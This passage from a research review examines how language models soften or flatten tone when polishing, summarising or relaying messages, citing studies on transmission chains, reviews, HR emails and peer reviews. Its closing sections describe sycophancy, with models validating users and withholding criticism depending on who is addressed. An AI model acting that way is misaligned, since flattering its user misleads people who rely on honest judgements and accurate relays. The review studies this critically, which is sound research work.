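Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Some read the original and others read a version that had been through the 100 steps and the final step for a human reader. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with Cohen's d where the researchers report it.

| Text | Statement that readers rated | Original | Transmitted | Cohen's d |
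|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeteners, hedged | The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | – |
| Sweeteners, assertive | The author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 | – |
| Data privacy | Presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 | 0.92 |
| Data privacy | I understand this issue well | 4.71 | 3.39 | 0.85 |
| Controversial campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 | 1.78 |
| Flat post | Feels like a genuine expression of feelings | 5.25 | 3.72 | 0.97 |
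| Intense post | Feels like a genuine expression of feelings | 6.02 | 4.74 | 0.87 |
| Intense post | I understand how this person is feeling | 5.14 | 4.57 | – |

Readers of the transmitted news article also answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. The gap mostly reflects details missing from the transmitted version, such as how many jobs the renovation would create. (One table in the paper gives a higher score for the original, but it seems to be a misplaced figure from another question.)

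The researchers describe the transmitted texts as more credible and polished, but they asked about credibility, trust and persuasiveness, not polish, and only for the sweetener texts. The originals of those texts were deliberately extreme. One calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar" and another calls their results "beyond question", so almost any editor could have made them more believable. The claims also changed. The hedged original says the effect on weight is uncertain, while its transmitted version says people typically make up the calories by eating more later.

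The message does lose emotional resonance, but partly because of its form. The transmitted version of the intense post is a third-person report that "the user" feels "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety". Few people would call that a genuine expression of feeling, but readers' sense of how the writer felt fell only from 5.14 to 4.57, presumably because the report names the emotions.

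Each comparison used only one of the hundred transmitted versions the chains had produced, so another choice might have given different ratings. There was also no human summary of the same length for comparison. The campus text shrank from 273 words to two sentences that list the four considerations without any arguments, and a person who cut it that much might have seemed just as unfair.

### Relays of two or three steps

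Few ordinary messages pass through 100 models. A result after 50 or 100 steps can't show what happens after two, because the same total change could come from one large shift or many small ones. In the invented example above, 50 steps moved an angry text from −0.8 to −0.02. If every step had the same proportional effect, three steps would move it only to about −0.64, and the recipient would still see the anger. If the first step caused nearly all of the change, the anger would be gone before the second model received the text.

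The studies of long chains only partly show how much of the change happens early. Hedges in the news article had a half-life of one step, which suggests a large initial loss. Most of the loss of hope and disgust came within ten steps, but Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't score the first nine. Perez and colleagues compared scores after the first step with scores after later ones, and found significant differences less often for rephrasing than for the freer tasks. However, their test compares whole sets of scores, so it could miss one message becoming milder while another became harsher.

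Later steps may also add little because a model can start repeating earlier versions. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it soon began to repeat itself. One model alternated between "We start with a prologue" and "We begin with a prologue". With some randomness in word choice, new versions kept appearing for longer.

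The best evidence on the first few steps concerns certainty, which is part of a message's force. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences up to five times and compared each version with the original. A sixth model judged which of the two sounded more certain. For scientific findings, most of the change came at the first step, but for sentences from radiology reports it accumulated over later steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed about the same. Random errors by the judge should be about as common at every step, so they can't easily explain the doubling.

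Belem and colleagues note that the radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges and similar markers per word, which gave the models more to remove. A very tentative email might also give them more to remove. Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common for scientific findings, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

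*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when one assistant drafts a message and the recipient's assistant reads it. Each model received a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", then wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that position. The same model, with no memory of the first task, then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59% of the time. It nearly always recovered the two strong positions, but recovered "Agree" only 15% of the time and "Disagree" only 14%, usually because it reported a moderate view as a strong one.

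This is the opposite of flattening, perhaps because of the task. A model that expands the word "Agree" into a whole argument has to supply the reasons and emphasis itself, whereas Gemini in the longer chains was condensing a text that already had them. People who ask for help with an email usually provide more than a one-word position, so error rates for real messages could be much lower. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work from a third party's perspective and giving it more time to reason raised its score to 77.5%.

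Liu and colleagues also looked for the step that caused the errors. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned position was "Disagree", most readers did not see strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently did, so the second step introduced the exaggeration. When the position was "Agree", the readers found that all 20 arguments expressed disagreement, so the error came from the first step. The test covered only one proposition, so it can't show which step usually causes the errors.

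In practice, the sender and the recipient may also use different models. When Perez and colleagues alternated two models, the attractor was often between the attractors each model produced alone. In translation chains, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion.

Errors in a relay are also hard to catch. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), no party in such a chain can notice a divergence that arose earlier. The phone customer might approve a polite draft of her complaint without knowing that the company's assistant will condense it to "customer enquires about repair", which is all the support agent sees.

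A direct test of this relay would need four versions of each complaint: the original, a model's polished version, a model's summary of the original, and a model's summary of the polished version. A separate group of support staff would read each version and judge how angry the customer is and whether she will cancel. If the summary of the polished version seemed no milder than the summary of the original, polishing the message first would have done no further harm.

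## Experiments with writers and readers

A change of tone does less harm if the writer notices it before sending the message, or if the reader would have made the same decision anyway. Experiments with people can show whether either is true, which comparing texts can't, but so far they have mostly tested writers and readers separately.

### Writers who had a model to help

Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 native English speakers living in the United States write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly gave 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked, and barred the other 45 from using any AI.

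Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 were light users, who said it had written less than 40% of their essay and whose chat transcripts were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users. Twelve of the 55 refused to have the model generate any of their essay.

Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice than the control group did. The published test statistic implies a very large effect, with a Cohen's d of about 1.4. Heavy users also felt less creative, with a d of about 0.5, but were not significantly less satisfied with the result. In groups this small, a difference must be about half a standard deviation to be significant, so heavy users may still have been a little less satisfied.

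These writers apparently noticed that something was missing. Their ratings don't show that they could detect a change in tone, though, because someone who pastes in a model's paragraph knows she didn't write it, however much it sounds like her. Heavy users' essays did differ in ways that fit the complaint. They had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

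GPT-4o labelled each essay as arguing for, against or neither, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays fail to convey what their users thought.

The trial can't establish that heavy use of the model made essays neutral, because the researchers randomised access to the model but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one themselves. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits but not views on money, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with the essay.

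The properly experimental comparison is between all 55 people who had access to the model and the 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, access would have raised the share of neutral essays by only about a third (27/55 × 68.9% ≈ 34%), and a trial of this size could easily miss an increase that small. Abdulhai and colleagues reasonably didn't force anyone to use the model, because they wanted to see how people use one naturally. But only a trial that assigns some people to heavy use can separate the model's effect from the writer's choice to use it heavily.

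### Editing a draft back into one's own voice

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and tested how well 81 people could change the tone of a model's draft by editing it. Each participant chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or a letter of apology. They wrote alone for some of the tasks. For the others, they supplied a few details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

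The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | Result | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text and the model's draft | Editing brought the text closer to the writer's unassisted style | 0.55 |
| Edited text and the model's draft | Editing took the text further from the model's style | 0.41 |
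| Edited text, compared with both styles | It was still closer to the model's style than to the writer's own | 1.43 |
| Edited texts by different people, and unassisted texts by different people | The edited texts were more alike | 1.42 |

Editing moved each text toward its editor's own style more than toward other people's, so participants weren't just making the drafts sound generically human. Some switched to British spelling or added religious language. One changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But the changes were too small to undo the model's influence. An edited text was still more like other people's edited texts than like its editor's unassisted writing.

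The participants, however, rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations, so any difference is likely to be small. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit a model's draft for this kind of writing in future, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft unchanged.

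Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the measurements and the ratings. Writers may remove the well-known signs of model prose, such as dashes and the word "dive", and overlook the rest. Or the embeddings may reflect habits that writers don't consider part of their voice. The second explanation has some support, because edits that introduced nonstandard spelling or punctuation, which few people would consider part of their voice, brought a text closer to its writer's unassisted style.

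The embeddings may also exaggerate the gap. Participants did different tasks with and without the model, so the comparison might be between someone's wedding vows and the same person's letter of apology, which would differ in style anyway. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the edited texts captured people's styles.

These editors felt that their texts were their own, while the heavy users in the essay trial did not. The most likely reason is that the editors had worked on the drafts with that aim. If a few minutes of editing is enough to make a text feel like one's own, the writer's approval is weak evidence that the text has her voice. People who know her are best placed to judge, and neither study included them. A sister who receives the apology might notice at once that it isn't how her brother talks, or she might be touched and notice nothing.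 This experiment can't show which, because its letters contained invented details and were never sent.

### Shoppers who read a changed summary

Readers who see only the output cannot correct it. In the last section's chains, readers rated relayed texts differently from the originals. Alessa and colleagues tested a decision rather than a rating, and report that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

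The researchers added the experiment after a peer reviewer objected that their study assumed altered text would affect people's decisions without testing it. In their reply, they describe showing people either the original neutral or negative product reviews, or summaries that had wrongly made those reviews positive. According to UC San Diego, 70 people took part, and the products included headsets, headlamps and radios.

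Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the original. The "32%" is therefore a difference of about 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

An effect this large is very unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers' chi-squared test treats every decision as independent, although each person made several. If the two conditions were equal in size, the reported statistic implies roughly 690 decisions, or about ten per person, so someone who says yes to nearly everything would count about ten times. A test that allowed for this would give a weaker but probably still clear result.

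The more serious problem is how far the result applies. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, so the experiment shows what happens when a bad review becomes a good one. It would be surprising if that didn't sell more headphones. Such changes were also rare. Among the four models whose shifts the researchers counted by direction, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by just over one point:

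0.04 × 31.4 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Even that figure is probably too high, because at least as many summaries became less positive than their reviews, and those presumably put some buyers off. The claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary is therefore wrong for summaries in general. Ordinary summaries might not increase total sales but still lead some people to buy a product that its reviewer had warned against.

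The experiment also can't separate tone from content. A summary that makes a negative review positive has probably left out some of the faults, such as a broken hinge, so shoppers may be responding to the missing information rather than the tone. The summaries were presumably also shorter and tidier than the reviews. A third group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews would show how much of the effect came from the format. Testing tone by itself would require a fourth group that read summaries listing every fault in a cheerful voice.

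Participants also risked no money. Alessa told Live Science that changes in framing could matter more in summaries of healthcare documents or of students' profiles for school admissions. That seems right, though a doctor or an admissions officer may also have more reason than a shopper to open the original, which participants in the experiment could not do.

### Emails to a simulated colleague

The best results on softening come from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had people play a game as a human resources officer who must solve awkward problems by email. In one scenario, a newly hired engineer wants a private office, which is against company policy, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. In another, the player has to persuade a remote worker with a new baby to come back to the office. The study analysed more than 600 emails,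 some written by people, some by models, and some by people with a model rewriting their text.

Gemini 3 Flash scored every email for empathy and formality from 1 to 7, and human annotators largely agreed with the scores. The models' own emails nearly all scored high on both, while people's varied widely. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them similarly formal and empathetic, and the emails that had differed most from the models' own changed the most. The rewriting therefore made different writers' emails more alike as well as softer.

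It also seemed to work. People's own emails succeeded in 23.5% of attempts, compared with 48% for Qwen 3, 54% for Kimi K2, and between 22% and 28% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Human emails rewritten by a model often did better than those written by either the person or the model alone. For the refused office, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40% of the time when they wrote the email themselves and nearly 100% when they rewrote a person's.

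But no person received any of these emails. GPT-4o played the employees and also judged whether each email had succeeded. In the office scenario, the model playing the engineer wrote a reply and a private note about how he really felt. The judge's instructions for that scenario include the sentence "What he actually thinks should matter less." An email could therefore pass even if it left the engineer resentful, which a real HR officer would want to know.

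The choice of judge also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared the verdicts of many models and found that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.5 even between the most capable pairs. Weaker models judged emails that reminded the engineer of his higher salary favourably, while stronger ones judged them unfavourably. The advantage of rewriting may also be smaller with judges other than GPT-4o. The human baseline is probably too low, because players could try again after failing and some seem to have expressed annoyance at the game in curt emails.

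Tone can't fully explain the rewrites' success, either. The models' own emails were already formal and empathetic, yet the rewritten human emails often beat them, so something in what the people wrote must have helped. Nguyen and colleagues point to tact, which they define as getting the message across without saying too much. By that measure, many of the human emails were too blunt for GPT-4o and some of the models' emails were too careful. A rewrite that kept a person's brief, direct refusal and changed only its manner may have had about the right amount of tact.

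The researchers also tried the reverse, asking a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to make models' emails as cold and casual as possible. It failed unless they gave it examples written by people. Without the examples, it predicted blunt human emails much less accurately than other human emails (perplexities of 39 and 16, where lower is better). With the examples, the blunt emails were no longer harder to predict (11 and 15). A writer who wants to stay blunt may therefore have to give a small model like this one examples of blunt human writing.

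Sometimes a customer should stay blunt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that someone complaining to an inefficient, bureaucratic company may get through only with very strong wording, but every scenario in the game rewards the player for keeping someone calm. The phone customer who writes "Fix it or I'm cancelling" wants to worry the company, so a judge that rewarded empathy toward the recipient would be measuring the wrong thing.

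### Softening abuse on purpose

The case for changing someone's tone without being asked is stronger when the original would hurt people. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026) proposes that social media platforms rewrite abusive comments instead of deleting them. A filter would detect the abuse, a model would soften it, and readers would see only the softened version, with a notice that its style had changed.

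In the rewriting test, Microsoft's Phi-3 rewrote about 15,000 comments from each of two collections of hateful or toxic posts in four styles inspired by the writing tools in Windows Notepad. A classifier then gave each original and each rewrite one of six emotion labels. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Style | Hate speech collection | Toxic comment collection |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 58% | 57% |
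| Casual | 60% | 66% |
| Inspirational | 63% | 76% |
| Humorous | 63% | 71% |

The classifier labelled 10,240 of the toxic comments angry. After they were rewritten in the inspirational style, it labelled 8,814 of them happy. Hasan and colleagues conclude that rewriting can reduce emotional harm while preserving the meaning.

The labels are a poor basis for that conclusion. The classifier had also labelled 40% of the original posts in the hate speech collection as happy. This was partly because "happiness" was a broad category that included approval, desire and pride, and partly because the researchers made the classifier choose an emotion even for neutral text. A happy label is therefore weak evidence of whether a comment would hurt anyone. No people read the rewrites, and the study didn't measure whether they kept the original meaning.

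The original meaning seems unlikely to survive in many cases. If a comment's only point is to insult someone, removing the insult leaves no point to preserve. The toxic comment collection also includes threats. If "I know where you live" is rewritten as a cheerful remark about the neighbourhood, the recipient is spared some distress, but she also loses her reason to lock the door or call the police. A notice that the style has changed wouldn't tell her that the original was a threat.

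Counting emotions doesn't capture other effects of the rewriting. Bystanders who see a pleasant comment from an abusive person might trust him. He would have words attributed to him that he never chose. The platform's comment section would be calmer and show fewer signs of its problem with abuse.

### Who benefits and who loses information

The same softening can help one person and harm another. When an HR officer asks a model to make her refusal to an engineer kinder, she gets a better email and he is spared a careless one. He loses some evidence of her attitude, but she was entitled to hide her impatience and could have done so without a model. The loss is greater if everyone does this, because when every email from HR is warm and formal, the engineer can't tell from the tone which officer would actually help him.

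When a summary softens a review, its reader may lose money as well as information. Quan and Shen argue that softened hotel summaries help the worst hotels most, because they make differences in quality look smaller. Hotels with poor reviews would gain guests, which would hurt both those guests and the better hotels. Quan and Shen compare this to what economists call the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so its owner has less reason to sell. The argument is sound if the summaries do soften complaints, but the VADER scores behind it can't establish that.

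Softening seems easiest to defend when the reader has agreed to lose the information it removes. A support agent who reads abuse all day might reasonably ask for summaries that mention a customer's anger but omit the insults, as long as she could still open the original. Hasan and colleagues' proposal could work similarly if the notice specified what the model had removed and the reader could choose to see it.

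### Peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Tone and judgement can also shift across a whole institution. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detector called Pangram classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews as model-generated. For around 9,000 papers, the researchers compared one review classed as fully human with one classed as fully model-written.

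According to the paper's abstract, the model-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.30. The paper gives this as 10%, though it is closer to 7%. Reviewers could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so the same difference would result if 15% of the model-written reviews had scored a paper one step higher and the rest had given the same score. That could still decide whether some borderline papers are accepted.

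The reviews also differed in what they discussed, according to a model that labelled the strengths and weaknesses in each. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to praise it. The model-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that people used models mainly for better papers, but the reviewers themselves may still differ. Someone who breaks the rules to save time may also be less expert, less invested in the outcome or more generous, and might have given the higher score without a model's help. The detector can also make mistakes. If it tends to flag the polished, formal prose of some human reviewers, their scores will count as the model's.

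Above all, nobody knows what the reviewers who used a model thought of the papers. One may have written harsh notes that the model softened into mild criticism. Another may have uploaded the paper and submitted whatever came back, so there was no opinion to soften. A third may have chosen the score herself and had the model write only the text. All three reviews would look the same in the data. The higher scores also don't show that the wording was gentler, because Abdulhai and colleagues compared scores and topics, not tone.

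To test for softening, a conference could ask reviewers to record a score and a few blunt sentences before writing the full review, then let a randomly chosen group use a model. If that group's final scores rose more than those of reviewers who wrote alone, the model would be the likely cause. Comparing the blunt sentences with the full reviews would show whether a reviewer who began with "the main result is wrong" ended up with "the main result would benefit from further clarification".

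## Why models shift tone: training, politeness and sycophancy

Models may change people's tone for at least three reasons. A model may move every text toward its default register. It may have learned during training that people like pleasant text. Or it may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to please whoever it is addressing. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two messages to a company.

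| Explanation | Angry complaint | Gushing thank-you note | Does it matter who reads the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default register | Milder | Less gushing | No |
| Preference for pleasantness | Milder | As warm as before, or warmer | No |
| Sycophancy | Milder for the employee it criticises, but not for its author | Warmer for the employee it praises | Yes |

The HR emails that Nguyen and colleagues studied can't show whether models shift text toward a default register or toward pleasantness. Models moved the emails toward the top of the formality and empathy scales, so hardly any email could have started above a default and moved down to it. Traits that move in both directions are better evidence for a default register. Contractions, for example, became rarer in informal stories and perhaps slightly more common in formal ones.

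### What polishing removes

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how much of a message's tone remains after a model polishes it for its author. They gave four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." People had already rated the originals for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. A classifier trained on unpolished messages then scored both versions:

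retention = (correlation between polished scores and people's ratings) / (correlation between original scores and people's ratings)

Llama 3.1 8B's versions of the messages retained 42% of the signal for toxicity and 67% for politeness, but 86% for distress and 95% for empathy. Translating the messages into German and back retained at least 89% for every quality, though it changed only 21% of the words, compared with Llama's 36%. Rewording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the loss of hostility. Llama also removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any.

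Chen and Chen retrained the classifier on polished messages, which Sourati and colleagues did not do in their study of personal traits. The new classifier recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, so most of the loss was real.

Both a default register and a preference for pleasantness could explain the drop in hostility, but neither fits the results for distress very well. Llama's versions seemed more distressed than their sources at every level of source distress, and the calmest messages rose by 0.61 standard deviations. A preference for pleasantness would reduce distress, and a default register would make the most distressed messages calmer. Perhaps polished prose makes the writer's implied feelings explicit, or perhaps the classifier misclassifies some formal wording as distress.

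Llama also declined to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, nearly all of them very hostile. This suggests a fourth explanation, which is that developers train models not to write abuse, and some softening is a milder form of refusal.

### Training from human preferences

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a higher predicted reward, while a "KL penalty" discourages it from moving too far from the fine-tuned version:

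training score = reward − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

A larger β means the penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

If people tend to choose the gentler answer, training on their choices should make models gentler. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found some evidence of this preference in the data that developers use. Among pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% avoided direct guidance, compared with 54%. In another 10,000 pairs, 47% of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of the rejected ones.

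These differences are small, though training could amplify them by rewarding the same tendency thousands of times. The data also consist of a model's own replies to users, so they don't show whether people prefer a softened version of someone else's message.

### Two papers on neutral summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, argue that the KL penalty is the main reason preference training removes emotion from summaries. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then scored the summaries with sentiment classifiers. Lower variance in these scores means the summaries are more alike in sentiment.

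| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Every form of preference training lowered the variance. Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the ones written after reinforcement learning more neutral. This is reasonable evidence that preference training flattened these two models' summaries.

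The evidence against the KL penalty is much weaker. The penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version, whose variance was 0.210, so a stronger penalty (a higher β) should keep the variance closer to 0.210. In the table, it moves the variance further away. DPO has the same problem, since its β also controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Something else may have changed along with β, or the figures may be wrong.

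Krasitskii and colleagues also split each training update into the parts due to the reward, the penalty and a limit on the size of updates. In their table, 82% of the penalty's effects on emotional words were negative, compared with 58% of the reward's and 75% of the limit's. They attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but these percentages don't measure how much of the total suppression came from it.

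As a remedy, the paper proposes relaxing the penalty for emotional words. This raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167, which seems to support the paper's explanation. However, relaxing the penalty only lets the reward influence the model more, so it would restore emotion only if the reward favoured emotional words. The paper itself argues that neutral wording is the safest way to earn reward.

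*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, attributes 62% of all suppression to the penalty. Both papers conclude that Finnish and Hungarian, which have complex word endings, lose more emotion than English. The companion paper's figures support this, as the variance fell more in Hungarian (from 0.64 to 0.40) than in English (from 0.72 to 0.54). But in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, the variance after training was higher in Hungarian (0.175) than in English (0.121), which would make the Hungarian summaries less neutral. Because these results are inconsistent, neither paper is good evidence about which part of training matters.

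### Base models and their trained versions

A better test would compare how a base model and its preference-trained version rewrite the same messages. Nobody seems to have published one, and the most similar comparisons have mixed results.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the variety of styles in models' writing with that in human writing. A base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5-turbo failed completely on some texts, which clustered at nearly the same points on the style scales. This fits the idea that later training creates a default register. But instruction-tuned models have usually had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't show which one is responsible.

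The direction of the change may also depend on the developer. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 long dashes per 1,000 words across ten essays, and the instruction-tuned version used none. An OpenAI model used 14.03. The paper concludes that Meta's training suppressed the habit and OpenAI's amplified it. The Llama result is very weak evidence because it involves only about four dashes, but training plausibly gives each company's models a somewhat different default.

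### Hedging where people would be warm

Zhao and Hawkins studied how people and models give feedback. In each scenario, someone asks a speaker for an opinion of a performance, such as a presentation. The speaker's true opinion is rated from zero to three hearts, and the speaker may want to be informative, kind, or both.

In the first experiment, models chose from eight fixed replies, such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't bad". The larger models' choices mostly resembled those of people in an earlier study, with a correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o. Like people, they tended to say "wasn't terrible" about a poor performance when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. But when the speaker wanted only to be informative, people often said "was bad", while models sometimes still chose a softer reply.

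This experiment also included base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. If later training taught a general preference for kindness, a tuned model's default answers, given with no stated goal, should be more like its answers when asked to be kind. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between default and kind answers fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, while the correlation between default and informative answers rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.1 8B's default answers became more like its kind ones, and that model could barely do the task.

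In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. Both people and models used more compliments and other positive politeness when the speaker liked the performance. People also hedged less in these cases, but models kept hedging. Still, the overall difference in politeness strategies was small (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.023, where 0 means identical).

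A model relaying enthusiastic praise might make it sound more reserved for the same reason. This counts against the idea that models prefer pleasantness and fits a default register that is polite but cautious. The experiment is fairly close to relaying, because the models knew the speaker's opinion and wrote on the speaker's behalf, but they had no original message to preserve.

Another group of 156 people preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of trials. There is little sign that they liked the hedging, since the preferred and rejected replies used nearly the same mix of strategies. Zhao and Hawkins suspect participants may just have picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Training on choices like these would still reward model-like replies, including their hedges.

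### Pleasing the person addressed

*ELEPHANT* measures "social sycophancy", which Cheng and colleagues define as protecting the user's face too much. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and used GPT-4o to label the replies. On requests for general advice, models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies and avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 22% and 21% of people's replies.

A model that was kind about everyone would also score high on this test. To check whether models favour the user specifically, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, readers had decided that the original poster was not. The researchers used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. On average, models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15%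 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

Even this test doesn't isolate sycophancy, because a model that was lenient toward everyone would also clear both people. Rewriting the posts in the third person is more informative, because the model is then no longer addressing the person it judges. When the forum had found the post's author at fault, GPT-4o validated the author 76 percentage points more often than people did with the original posts, and 32 points more often with the third-person versions. The rate at which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% of conflicts to 35%, and the rate for Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, from 67% to 68%. Whether the person being judged was the one asking therefore affected the comforting language much more than the verdicts.

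In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, presenting each post in two ways. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions". In the other, the post appeared alone, as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld criticism from the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had criticised the narrator, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 46.3%, with the other models in between. Changes in the other direction were rare. GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its criticisms but criticised the user in only 3.5% of the cases where it had found no fault with the narrator.

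But the two prompts also differ in that only one explicitly asks for an evaluation, so a model may leave out a criticism partly because nobody requested it. The *ELEPHANT* results make this explanation more likely. When Llama 3.3 70B had to give a verdict, switching to the third person barely changed its verdicts.

Li and colleagues' second test avoids this problem. They kept the post as a message from the user and added a description of the user's recent mood. This increased the share of withheld criticisms by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points. The same post can get a gentler verdict because of how the user is described as feeling. But most of the effect occurred even when the user was described as happy, so any mention of feelings may make a model more careful.

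In a parallel test with 400 unpopular opinions, negative moods often led models to take no position. Sycophancy can thus make a reply more neutral as well as more agreeable, so a neutral summary can still be sycophantic.

The product around a model also affects its sycophancy. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of *ELEPHANT* on newer models, both in their consumer apps and through the APIs that developers use. Pooled across the measures, sycophancy was more common in the app for ChatGPT-5.3 (82% in the app, 64% through the API), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64% and 45%) and Gemini 3 Flash (57% and 47%). DeepSeek V4 Flash was the exception. It cleared both sides of a conflict in 43% of cases in the app but 82% through the API. The study can't show which features of the apps caused the differences. If rewriting follows a similar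 pattern, testing a model through its API could misjudge how much its app softens a message.

Companies may have little reason to fix this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points out that sycophancy increases engagement.

### From a model's own opinion to someone else's words

All of this evidence about sycophancy concerns what a model says in its own voice. A model gives its own opinion when it tells a user that she did nothing wrong, but when it summarises her complaint for the company it reports hers, and it could do so accurately even if it disagreed with her. Li and colleagues also measured stance and deliberately set tone aside, so a reply that still condemned the user, but very gently, would count as no change.

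There is reason to expect some sycophancy to carry over to summaries, because a summary, much like an open-ended reply, leaves the model free to choose what to mention, and leaving out a criticism is an easy way to please the person criticised. But a request for a summary also sets a definite task, and models' verdicts depended less on the person addressed when the prompt required a verdict. We can't tell from the sycophancy results alone which of these matters more.

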